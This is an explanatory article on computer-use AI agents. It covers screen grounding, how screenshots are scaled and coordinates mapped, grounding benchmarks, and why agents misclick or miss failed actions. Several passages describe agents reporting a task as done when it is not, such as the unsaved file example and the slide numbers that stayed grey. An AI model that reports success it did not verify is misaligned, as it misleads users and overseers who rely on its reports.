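# Why AI agents misclick: screen grounding as a limit on computer use, and whether fixing it reveals hidden ability

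## How does an AI agent use a computer through its screen?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks. The agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse and keyboard actions, and sometimes code. It uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Software called a harness captures the screen, carries out the actions the model requests, and gives the model its instructions and memory. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to models that work this way, for jobs such as filling in forms and editing documents.

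An agent that works from the screen can in principle use any program a person can use, with no special connection to it. But it has to click accurately. Agents sometimes click beside the control they meant to click, and they often carry on without noticing that an action did nothing.

### Saving a file, step by step

Suppose a user has a document called "budget" open in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and tells an agent to save it as "budget-2027" in the Reports folder without changing the old file. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, describes the loop that would follow.

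The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of 17 actions, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on a region. The model first requests a screenshot. From the image, it has to work out that a document is open, a menu bar runs along the top and no dialog is in the way. It then chooses to open the File menu and writes the action as structured text, such as a left click at (28, 40), counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The harness performs the click. If it shrank the screenshot before sending it, it first has to scale the coordinates back up, because they refer to the smaller image. A new screenshot shows the open menu, and the loop repeats as the model clicks "Save As", looks at the dialog, switches to the Reports folder, types the new name, clicks Save and looks at the screen again. The loop ends when the model replies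 without requesting an action or when the harness reaches its limit on turns.

Anthropic tells developers that after a click, the harness can return just a short text such as "OK". This confirms that the harness performed the click, but the model needs a new screenshot to see what changed, if anything. Models can also send several actions in one reply, such as clicking in a name field, typing the text, and requesting a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and drops the rest if one cannot run. A click that lands beside the name field still runs, so the harness then types the text into whatever had keyboard focus.

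*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. The computer is in a state s. The agent receives an observation o and emits an action a, and a transition function T takes the computer to a new state s′ = T(s, a). This repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A reward function then scores the result between 0 and 1. The state is only partially observable because a screenshot leaves out much of it, including whether the file on the disk matches the document in the window.

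### Four abilities, four ways to fail

Getting through this loop takes at least four abilities, and the file example can break on any of them.

Planning is deciding what to do next, and in what order, while keeping track of everything the user asked for. An agent with a planning problem opens the dialog, types "budget-2027" and clicks Save without switching to the Reports folder. It saves the file in the wrong place even though every click hit its intended target.

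Grounding means turning a description of a target into its location on the screen. For example, an agent may correctly choose "Save As" but click a few pixels too low, on "Save a Copy", the next entry in the menu. This mistake is hard to notice because the dialog that opens looks much the same, and a file with the right name appears in the right folder. But the original document is still open, so any later edits go into the file the user wanted left alone.

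Knowing what a control does is separate from finding it. An agent might click "Save" accurately, expecting the program to ask for a name, and overwrite the old file instead. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge separately from grounding by drawing a marker around the relevant control and asking about it. The test had 3,483 multiple-choice or yes/no questions across 292 applications. The models generally knew what individual controls were for. They did worse at reading a control's state (such as whether a button is enabled or text is selected), predicting what an action would do, and judging whether a task was finished.

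That last weakness overlaps with a failure of verification, which is checking whether an action had the intended effect. Suppose a file called "budget-2027" already exists in the folder. Clicking Save opens a dialog to confirm replacing it, but the agent doesn't look and tells the user that the job is done, although nothing has been saved to disk. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) explains why looking may not be enough. It divides the state of a desktop into what is visible, what the application holds out of sight (the clipboard, unsaved changes), what is on disk, which processes are running, and the context of the task. A screenshot shows only the visible part, so quite different states can produce nearly identical images. For example, a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude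 sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking, and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot and assess each step.

In three of these four cases, the user finds no correct "budget-2027" in the Reports folder, and in the "Save a Copy" case the damage comes later. It is hard to tell from a missing file which ability failed, and much of the disagreement about what limits these agents comes from that difficulty.

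### Grounding as a function

Of the four, grounding has the cleanest definition. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, give the standard version. Take a screenshot I that is W pixels wide and H pixels high, and a description g of the target. Grounding is a function that returns a point on the screen:

G(I, g) = (x, y), with 0 ≤ x < W and 0 ≤ y < H.

Each test item also has a bounding box b, a rectangle that a human annotator or a program drew around the target. The model never sees this box. Its answer is correct if (x, y) lies inside b, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Some models return a rectangle instead of a point, and *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the centre of that rectangle as the answer.

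The rule is crude, which affects how to read the scores. A miss by one pixel scores the same as a miss by a thousand. The function always returns a point, so it cannot indicate that the target is absent. The rule also ignores which action the agent performs. As Pillai and colleagues point out, an agent can pick the right spot and then right-click when it should have left-clicked. Each item also has only one box. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on training small grounding models, includes in its formal definition that a description may fit several elements and that only the annotated one counts. For example, a word processor often has a Save entry in a menu and a Save icon on the toolbar. A model that chooses the icon when the annotator boxed the menu entry scores zero for a click that would have worked.

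The description g matters as much as the screenshot. *GoClick* (2026), on another small grounding model, lists the usual kinds of description: by position ("the button at the top right"), by appearance ("the blue submit button"), by function ("the login field"), or by a mixture of these. Descriptions by function require knowledge of what controls do, so a wrong answer may not be a grounding error. To separate grounding from this knowledge, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, rewrote every instruction in their test so that it needed no knowledge of software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose on the same screenshots with the same targets. So some apparent grounding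 errors on such tests occur because the model doesn't know, for example, that a funnel icon means "filter".

### What the agent receives and what it sends back

The example assumed that the agent receives only pixels and outputs only coordinates. Developers can choose other inputs and outputs, and that choice determines how much grounding the model has to do.

| What the agent receives | How it points at the Save button | Main drawback |
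|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | Produces x and y itself | All of the grounding falls on the model |
| Accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems keep for screen readers | Reads the button's position from the list | Long, slow to build, and incomplete for some software |
| Structure of a web page | Names the element | Covers only what is inside the browser |
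| Screenshot with numbered labels over the elements | Gives the number | Cannot choose an element that has no label |

With an accessibility tree, an agent can find the button by reading, but the trees can be large and slow to generate. Xie, Zhang and colleagues report that a raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so they had to filter it down to the type, name, text, position and size of each relevant element. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, measured between 3 and 26 seconds to generate one tree, in addition to the extra text the model has to read at every step.

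A technique called Set-of-Marks puts numbered labels on the elements in a screenshot, so that the model can ground an instruction by choosing a number. This helps only if the right element has a label, and Fu and colleagues show a case in which the labelling skipped the toolbar button the instruction asked for. In the original OSWorld experiments, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model, did slightly worse with numbered labels than with a plain screenshot and the accessibility tree. Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the labels cluttered the screen, since every cell of a spreadsheet is an element. They also noted that some tasks need a precise point, which a label on a whole element cannot supply. Although screenshots alone gave low scores at the time, they argued that agents should eventually rely on them alone, because a screenshot is the only input that requires no support from the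 software.

To act, an agent may send coordinates, an element's number or name, or code. OpenAI's current developer guide recommends code for its GPT-6 Astra model because a single script can combine many actions with loops and conditions. But code can still misclick. A script for PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys, typically contains coordinates that the model worked out from a screenshot. A script for Playwright, a library that controls web browsers, can instead identify a button by its name in the page's structure, without coordinates. An agent with access to a command line could also copy "budget" to "budget-2027" in one line without opening a menu. Anthropic notes that Claude typically has command-line and text-editing tools alongside the mouse and keyboard, so a "computer-use" agent's score may partly reflect work done without using the screen.

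### One model or two

Claude, working through Anthropic's tool, reads the screenshot, decides what to do and writes the coordinates itself. Other systems split the work between a planner, which decides on the next step and describes the target in words, and a grounder, which turns that description into a point. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) tested a grounder in this arrangement, with a general-purpose model describing the targets.

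Agent S2, an open-source system that Abhyankar and colleagues studied, starts a task by retrieving documents about similar procedures. At each step, it takes a screenshot, a large model (GPT-4.1 in their study) plans what to do, and a much smaller one (UI-TARS-7B) supplies the coordinates, which is called grounding. The system then acts and takes a new screenshot, and the large model reflects on whether the action achieved its goal. The large model's input includes a history that grows with every step, while the smaller model gets only one screenshot and a short request, and outputs 12 tokens. Planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the total time, depending on the application, and grounding took 3% to 6%.

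One drawback of splitting the work is that a vague description from the planner may not be enough for the grounder to locate the target. But the split is very useful for research, because researchers can replace the grounder, keep the planner the same and see what changes. Planning and grounding are harder to separate in a single model, though a model that is better at one isn't always better at the other. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than Claude Opus 4.6, the more expensive model.

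### What the tests measure

Researchers test these agents in two main ways. The first is single-screenshot tests, which measure grounding alone. The agent gets one image and a description of a target, and clicks once, with no consequences. The best-known hard test of this kind is ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and Excel. Li and colleagues had people with at least five years' experience of each program record the screens and draw boxes around the targets, and reviewers removed ambiguous instructions. The targets cover 0.07% of the screen's area on average. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that would be a square about 38 pixels wide, compared with about 204 pixels for the average target in the earlier ScreenSpot test.

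Xie, Deng and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions rarely occur in ordinary use. The objection is fair, because ScreenSpot-Pro turned off the display scaling that normally enlarges controls on high-resolution screens, and captured both monitors where the user had two. Their own test, OSWorld-G, has 564 items on 720p and 1080p screens taken from real agent runs. Some require precise actions, such as placing the cursor between two particular characters. In another 54, the target isn't on the screen and the correct response is to refuse, but eight of the 13 models they tested never did. Fu and colleagues leave those 54 items out of their scoring, so OSWorld-G figures from different papers are not always comparable.

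Whole-task tests have the agent carry out a task on a live machine, then check the result. OSWorld has 369 such tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, and the median one took a person just under two minutes. A script inspects the final state, such as the saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, regardless of how the agent got there. The best agent scored 12% in 2024, and by July 2026 scores had passed 85% on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests longer work, with 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. An expense claim, for instance, may involve email, a bank's website and an old reimbursement portal, with a new message arriving halfway through. The paper reports both the share of tasks an agent completes and a partial score over an average of 27 checkpoints per task, because an agent can do most of a long task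 and still fail it.

Neither kind of test fully measures the loop. A single-screenshot test cannot measure verification because it has no second screenshot, and it does not measure planning because someone else has already done it. A whole-task test exercises all four abilities but gives only one result, which also depends on the harness and on chance variation in the machine's behaviour. Pillai and colleagues observe that even a pass can mislead, when the agent misread the screen but the mistake happened not to matter.

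### Missing or merely hidden?

A low score on a whole-task test therefore does not show whether the model lacks the ability to do the work or has the ability but cannot carry it out with the mouse. Researchers use "latent capability" for an ability that a model has but does not show under the conditions of a test, and "elicitation" for bringing it out. Xie, Deng and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, completed 5% of OSWorld's tasks when it produced its own clicks. When it only wrote instructions in words, and a small grounder called Jedi turned them into actions, the pair completed about 23% within 15 steps and 27% within 100, without any retraining of GPT-4o. The gain may reflect planning ability that GPT-4o already had but could not use because it clicked inaccurately. Jedi may also have supplied knowledge that GPT-4o lacked, since its training data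 paired icons with their functions as well as their positions. The distinction matters in practice because a latent ability can appear as soon as somebody attaches a better tool to a model already in use, whereas a missing one has to come from somewhere else, such as further training.

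## Why do agents miss the thing they mean to click?

GPT-4o could identify the right button for Jedi to click, but often missed when it tried to click the button itself. Recognising a button takes much less detail than clicking it, which requires a position accurate to a few pixels. A model can lose some of that accuracy at every step between the screen and the mouse. Some of the loss comes from simple arithmetic, and some from how models learn to point.

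### From pixels to coordinates

The first step is usually to shrink the screenshot, because larger images take more computation. Anthropic sets two limits on the images its models receive. On its standard tier, neither side can exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image can't cost more than 1,568 visual tokens, the pieces in which a model takes in a picture. An image W pixels wide and H pixels high costs

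⌈W / 28⌉ × ⌈H / 28⌉

tokens, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A high-resolution tier, available for some models, raises the limits to 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens. Anthropic's service shrinks anything larger, so a standard-tier model sees a 1920×1080 screenshot at 1456×819. Thin lines and narrow gaps between icons can blur together in the process, and no later step can recover them from the smaller image.

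The 28 in the formula is the size of a patch, one of the small squares the model divides the image into. The model's vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the patch's contents. From then on, the model works only with these vectors. A vector may record that there is a floppy-disk icon near the left edge of the patch, but only if such details were useful in training.

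The model also needs the position of each patch in the image, which usually comes from position embeddings, extra signals that mark each patch's place. Some systems discard patches to save computation, but they have to keep the original positions of the rest, or the remaining targets would appear to move. *FocusUI* (2026) presents a grounding method that discards patches while preserving the positions of those it keeps.

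Most models then write the location as text, such as [640, 60] in an example from Anthropic's documentation, predicting the numbers token by token, as they do words. *GUI-Actor* (2025), a paper from Microsoft and two universities, identifies several weaknesses in this approach. Nothing in the model's design ties the numeral 640 to a particular part of the image, so the model has to learn the connection from a great many examples. Training usually treats only one point per target as correct, so it penalises the model for choosing another point on the same button. The coordinates specify a pixel, but each of the vectors behind them represents a whole patch of the image, so the model has to infer the position within the patch. Ordinary text training also doesn't account for how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the right answer is 640, then 641 and 649 each have one wrong digit, although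 641 is almost certainly a hit.

Finally, a mistake in scaling the coordinates back up to the real screen can turn a correct answer into a misclick. Suppose a developer looks only at Anthropic's edge limit and assumes that a 1920×1080 screenshot shrinks to 1568×882, when the model actually receives it at 1456×819. A button 1,000 pixels from the left edge appears at 758 in the model's image, and the model correctly outputs 758. The harness multiplies by 1920/1568 instead of 1920/1456 and clicks at 928, which is 72 pixels too far left. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, so clicks on the File menu would still land and the developer might not notice for a while.

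Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends shrinking screenshots before sending them, and calls this the highest-impact change. Shrinking loses detail, but the service would shrink a large screenshot anyway, and a developer who does it first knows the exact scale for converting the model's coordinates back to the full-size screen. If an agent misses because the scale is wrong, the fix belongs in the harness, since a better model would miss by just as much. Even correct coordinates can miss if the screen changes before the click lands.

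### A 24-pixel icon on a 4K screen

Suppose an agent works on a 3840×2160 screen and wants to click a toolbar icon 24 pixels wide. The harness shrinks the screenshot threefold to 1280×720, which *computer use best practices*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's guidance, lists as the default for the Claude 4.6 models. The icon is now 8 pixels wide. If the model picks a point 5 pixels to the right of the icon's centre, the click lands 15 pixels to the right on the real screen. The icon extends only 12 pixels from its centre, so the click misses. If another icon starts immediately to the right, the agent clicks that one instead.

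The patches are coarser still, each covering 84 by 84 pixels of the real screen, which is enough for a three-by-three block of these icons. In the worst case, a single vector has to encode what all nine look like and how they are arranged. Rounding the coordinates to whole numbers matters much less, because it moves the point by at most half a pixel in the small image, or 1.5 pixels on the real screen.

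The next table repeats the calculation for other image sizes, using Anthropic's formula for the number of tokens.

| Image the model receives | Visual tokens | Icon width in that image | Real pixels across one patch | Real size of a 5-pixel error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1280×720 | 1,196 | 8 | 84 | 15 | Miss |
| 1456×819 (standard-tier limit) | 1,560 | 9 | 74 | 13 | Miss |
| 2576×1449 (high-resolution limit) | 4,784 | 16 | 42 | 7.5 | Hit |
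| 3840×2160 (no shrinking) | 10,764 | 24 | 28 | 5 | Hit |

The full screenshot would be more than twice the high-resolution tier's limit. The table also uses a simplified error of 5 pixels for every image size, though the actual error may grow with the image. Still, extra resolution seems to help. According to the same summary of Anthropic's guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 narrowed Sonnet 4.6's lead in clicking accuracy because of its higher resolution limits.

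Cropping is a more efficient way to restore the lost pixels. If the harness cuts out a 1280×720 region around the toolbar and sends it without shrinking it, the icon is 24 pixels wide again and the image uses no more tokens than before. But a person or a model has to know roughly where to crop.

### Pointing without writing numbers

If writing coordinates as text is part of the problem, a model could point in some other way. The system in *GUI-Actor* produces a special pointer token where the coordinates would normally go. It then compares the pointer's vector, z, with a vector zᵢ for each patch, and turns the results into weights:

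aᵢ = exp(z · zᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights add up to 1, so they form a heat map over the screenshot, with the highest values where the model thinks the target is.

The training also avoids treating a single point as the only correct answer. The researchers marked every patch that overlapped the target's box as correct and divided the desired weight equally among them. If a button touches four patches, each gets a desired weight pᵢ of about a quarter. The training minimises Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/aᵢ), where aᵢ is the heat map's weight for patch i. This sum falls to zero when the heat map matches the desired weights.

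A heat map can have several peaks, so the researchers trained a second small model to choose among them. It checks up to 20 candidates, each marked on the screenshot with a red circle, to judge whether the spot fits the instruction. It accepts the first candidate that passes a confidence threshold. This check happens before the click, so it can reject a wrong target but can't detect whether the click worked.

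Without this second model, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 40.7% or 44.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, depending on the underlying model. UI-TARS-72B, about ten times the size, had scored 38.1%. The researchers also trained only the new pointing component, about 100 million parameters, and left the underlying model unchanged. With the second model checking candidates, this version roughly matched the best earlier systems. That suggests the patch vectors already held much of the information about location, and that part of the difficulty was writing it out as numbers.

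But if nine icons share a patch, choosing the right patch doesn't determine which icon to click. Models can also score well by writing out coordinates, as the Claude models do. One of them has since scored 87% on the same test.

### Small icons in professional software

The screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro average 3267×1727 pixels, according to *FocusUI*, and the largest is 6016×3384. At the average size, a typical target would be a square about 63 pixels wide. A person can click that comfortably, but early models worked with much smaller images. Li and colleagues note that QwenVL's were 448×448 pixels. At that size, the same target would be less than 9 pixels wide, and QwenVL got 0.1% of the test right.

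The best model in their original experiments, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues then cropped a 1024×1024 region around the model's first guess and asked it again, which raised its accuracy to 40.2% with no further training. A smaller crop of 512×512 gave only 25.1%, probably because it removed surroundings that the model needed for orientation. They also had GPT-4o direct the search by suggesting where the target was likely to be and what would be near it (for example, that a "new" button usually sits near "delete"). That brought the score to 48.1%, although GPT-4o had scored only 0.8% by itself. How much hidden ability these gains reveal depends on how much the search added.

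Later systems learned to do the search during training. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) describes a model that learned from just 18,500 examples to use tools to narrow its focus step by step. It reached 52.8%. All of these results are now out of date, and the newest scores come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Published | Cropping or search | ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy |
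|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | January 2025 | None | 18.9% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | January 2025 | One crop | 40.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | January 2025 | Guided search | 48.1% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | June 2025 | None | 44.6% |
| GUI-Spotlight | October 2025 | Step-by-step focusing | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | None | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | None | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | None | 92.7% |

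(The Fable 5 figure comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.) All three 2026 models do far better without tools than the 2025 systems did with them. GPT-6 Astra still misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets, but small targets on large screens are now much less of a barrier.

Target size is only part of the difficulty. OS-Atlas-7B located 28.1% of targets with a text label but only 4.0% of icons without one. Cropping helped with both, but even the guided search found just 22.4% of the icons, compared with 64.1% of the text targets. Li and colleagues give some plausible reasons. Professional programs have too many functions to label them all, so their designers assume that users know the icons. Many icons also have specialised meanings that rarely appear in the web pages on which models train.

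Agents also miss when they confuse controls that look or sound alike. In one example, OS-Atlas-7B was told to delete a file or folder while a file manager was open in front of the code editor Visual Studio Code. It chose a file tab in the editor. Cropping the picture around that guess cut out the correct button. A guided search succeeded because it looked for the right window first and then for the toolbar within it. An agent with good fine precision can therefore still miss by hundreds of pixels because it chose the wrong part of the screen.

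### Sliders, dates and other exact settings

Sliders are harder to operate than buttons because the agent has to set a particular value, while a click anywhere inside a button works. For example, a volume slider that runs from 0 to 100 over 200 pixels has 2 pixels per unit. If the screenshot is shrunk threefold, each of its pixels covers 3 screen pixels, or 1.5 units of volume. A model that gives whole-number coordinates in that screenshot can't select some of the values, however well it sees the slider. Dragging also requires two accurate points, one to pick up the handle and one to release it.

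*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this sort of control with 2,209 items, of which 810 come from desktop software, 701 from the web and 698 from mobile apps. The items cover 23 types of control, including sliders, date pickers and colour selectors. Each has a screenshot, an exact goal state and two instructions. For the first instruction, the model points to the control. For the second, it points to where it would act to reach the goal, and if the action is a drag, only the release point counts.

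The researchers drew two boxes for each item to separate finding a control from operating it. One surrounds the whole control, and the other surrounds the part that would change its state as required. They drew both boxes again for the layout after the change, since a control may move or change size. The main score requires the second point to fall in the operating box for the new layout and the control to be in exactly the goal state.

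Of the eight models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best was UGround-7B, a small open model that specialises in grounding. It found the right control 53.0% of the time, but reached the exact state only 22.8% of the time (32.8% on web pages, its best result). Gemini 2.5 Flash found 36.4% of the controls and set 10.0% correctly, but set only 0.7% correctly on desktop software. The gap between finding and operating a control was largest for continuous controls, such as sliders and video seek bars, and much smaller for steppers, the small buttons that raise or lower a value by a fixed amount.

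Ji and colleagues then gave some of the models hints from a helper model: a description of the target, a box around it, or both. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the description alone made almost no difference. The box alone raised its exact-state score from 17.6% to 26.1% on mobile and from 0.7% to 13.1% on desktop. With both hints, the average gain was 14.9 points.

Gemini improved nearly as much when the helper was also Gemini 2.5 Flash as when it was GPT-4o. So the model could often produce a useful box when asked for one separately, but it did much worse when it clicked directly. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is placing the point accurately. The result for descriptions supports this, because a description should have helped more if the model had mainly been confused about which control to use.

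The low scores should be read with caution, partly because the models date from 2024 and 2025, before the large gains on ScreenSpot-Pro. The benchmark also uses static screenshots and takes the final state from annotations, so the models never operated the controls. Ji and colleagues found that models that hit the operating box nearly always reached the goal state, but a static test is unlikely to show otherwise. The test allows only one attempt, while a real agent can move a slider, see that it reads 40, and nudge it with the arrow keys, or type the number if the program has a field for it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a single action is rarely enough than that agents usually leave sliders at the wrong value.

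### Does more reasoning help?

General tests of vision give some reason to doubt that current models aim better when they reason at length before acting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and four closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

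Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. That partly explains the 73%, so the figure doesn't show what share of mistakes vision causes in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. The models are improving quickly, though, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress over the previous six months.

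Reasoning helped even less on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a Scale Labs benchmark of questions about photographs and video, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that people scored 93.1% and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Scale Labs attributed 94% of the errors to vision and only 5% to logic. More reasoning didn't fix these errors and sometimes lowered accuracy, and cropping had very little effect.

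The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a model can click accurately without being good at vision in general. Interfaces are in some ways an easy case because they have sharp edges, standard shapes and a lot of text. The effect of cropping also differs between ScreenSpot-Pro and Humanity's Sixth Sense. Cropping more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, presumably because the model had too few pixels to work with. In the scenes from Humanity's Sixth Sense, the clue may be large enough to see, but the model doesn't identify it as relevant.

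Whether reasoning helps an agent click accurately probably depends on why it misses. Reasoning can help it decide which window to search or which of two Save icons to use, as GPT-4o's guidance did for OS-Atlas-7B. If two icons merged when the screenshot shrank, however, reasoning can't separate them, and the agent needs a higher-resolution view, which Anthropic's zoom action can provide.

The consistency results from Humanity's First Exam raise the question of whether a model with a grounding score of 92.7% always misses the same 7% of targets or occasionally misses almost any of them. If it always misses the same ones, developers could give the agent keyboard shortcuts for those controls. If the misses vary, a retry would usually succeed, provided the agent noticed that it had missed.

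## Why do agents fail to notice that an action failed?

An agent can retry a missed click only if it notices the miss. A person usually notices at once, because the button doesn't react and nothing opens. An agent gets a screenshot some seconds later and has to work out from it whether the click worked.

### A missed click produces no error

Every point on the screen is a valid place to click. When an agent tries to click Save, the harness correctly reports that it performed the click, even if the click landed on a neighbouring button or empty background.

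*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper that treats AI agents as control systems, contrasts this with the command line. A command ends with an exit code, a number that signals success or failure, so an agent that tries to copy a missing file finds out immediately. But actions on the command line tend to have larger consequences and are harder to undo.

If a click lands on empty background, nothing happens, and the unchanged screen is a clue that the action failed. A click on a neighbouring control is harder to catch because it changes the screen in a way that can look like progress, as when "Save a Copy" opens a dialog much like the one for "Save As". A click can also hit its target and still do the wrong thing. *CUADebug* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents' failures, describes an agent that had to turn some faint slide numbers red. It clicked once on a number, which selected the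 frame around the text instead of the text. It then applied the formatting and reported success, but the number stayed grey. The mistake only became visible many steps after the click that caused it.

Even when an agent notices that something is wrong, the screenshot often doesn't show why. *Tactile* (2026), a paper on giving agents more information about the controls they use, notes that pixels usually don't show whether a control is enabled or has keyboard focus. A step may fail because the screenshot was out of date, the target was ambiguous, the harness converted the coordinates wrongly, the text went to another window or the program didn't respond. These causes need different remedies. For example, waiting helps if the program is slow, but not if the coordinates are wrong.

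### Why another screenshot may not settle it

An agent can't always tell that an action failed by looking at the screen again. Pillai and colleagues point out in Desktop-Delta Bench that a screenshot shows the visible part of a desktop's state, but not the hidden, saved and running parts or the context of the task.

If an agent presses Ctrl+S while another window has the keyboard focus, the document stays unsaved, and the only sign may be one character in its title bar. A screen can also change for reasons unrelated to the action, such as a blinking cursor or a notification. An agent therefore can't tell whether an action worked just by checking whether the screen changed.

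The timing of screenshots makes failures harder to notice. Current agents typically take one screenshot every 3 to 5 seconds, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026), so an "upload failed" message that disappears after two seconds can be missed entirely. An agent may also take a screenshot before the program has finished drawing. If it clicks Export and sees no dialog, it may click again, and the second click may land on the dialog that has just opened.

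A simple precaution is to wait after each action. *OSWORLD 2.0* used a three-second pause, which adds almost 16 minutes per task over the 318 tool calls that Claude Opus 4.7 averaged. Some exports and uploads still take longer than three seconds.

### How well do models read a change on the screen?

Desktop-Delta Bench (July 2026) tests whether models understand what has changed between screenshots. Its 2,013 items come from recordings of people doing office work in about 15 applications on an Ubuntu machine. A program captured the screen ten times a second and logged every click and keystroke, so the correct answers come from the log. A second person then reviewed each item.

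In 1,550 of the items, the model sees screenshots from before and after a single action. It has to decide whether the action was a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and give details such as the text or keys. The other 463 items each have three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, which the model has to put in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to exclude it and order the other two. The model doesn't know whether a set contains a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and random guessing would get 8.3% right.

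Pillai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and four open models. The table gives the best result from any model for each kind of action. For drags, for example, the F1 score combines the share of actual drags the model recognised with the share of its "drag" answers that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Action | Pairs | Best F1 score | Best share with exact details |
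|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 1,098 | 0.96 | Scored by distance |
| Drag | 172 | 0.76 | Scored by distance |
| Scroll | 33 | 0.72 | 90.9% (direction) |
| Text entry | 135 | 0.95 | 84.4% (text) |
| Key command | 112 | 0.66 | 46.4% (keys) |

The score for clicks is less impressive than it looks, because about 71% of the pairs show clicks and a model that always answered "click" would score 0.83. No model recognised more than 63.4% of the drags. Key commands were even harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the only trace a shortcut leaves on the screen is its effect, which can be slight.

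Gemini 3.6 Flash was best at ordering, with 65.1% of the ordinary sets correct and 65.7% of those with a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 found the decoy 97.1% of the time but got only 51.4% of the sets with a decoy completely right. So when it had found the decoy, it put the other two screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

More reasoning changed results by at most 4.5 percentage points. Sets from recordings in which the situation changed midway, such as a meeting being cancelled late, were especially difficult, and no model averaged more than 48% on them. Two of the open models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, often repeated the order in which they received the pictures, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their wrong answers.

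Most of the models tested, or their immediate predecessors, had scored between 73% and 83% on OSWorld, so an agent can evidently complete many short tasks without being good at reading changes on the screen. This is partly because an agent has information that the test leaves out. It has a record of what it just tried to do and why, and the harness normally gives it screenshots in the right order.

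In another respect, the test is easier than real work. The reviewers kept only 1,550 of 2,732 candidate pairs, excluding those in which the second screenshot didn't clearly show the action's effect and those that more than one action could explain. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes the cases that matter most here, such as an incomplete save, a slow dialog or a click that did nothing. The benchmark therefore doesn't directly test whether models notice failed actions, though it does show that they have trouble reading many changes even when the evidence is clear.

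### What agents do after an action fails

Sometimes an agent repeats the failed action. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WorkArena, a benchmark of tasks in business software, in which the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results" and the screenshot stayed the same. The paper calls this a feedback-blind no-op, the largest category of genuine failure in its audit of 150 failed runs.

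A feedback-blind agent has a workable plan but doesn't notice that a step had no effect. If an agent repeats itself because it can't come up with an alternative, Dong and colleagues count that as a planning failure instead. In the WorkArena run, every screenshot contained the words "No Results", so neither hidden state nor slow drawing can explain the failure. More or sharper screenshots would probably not have helped.

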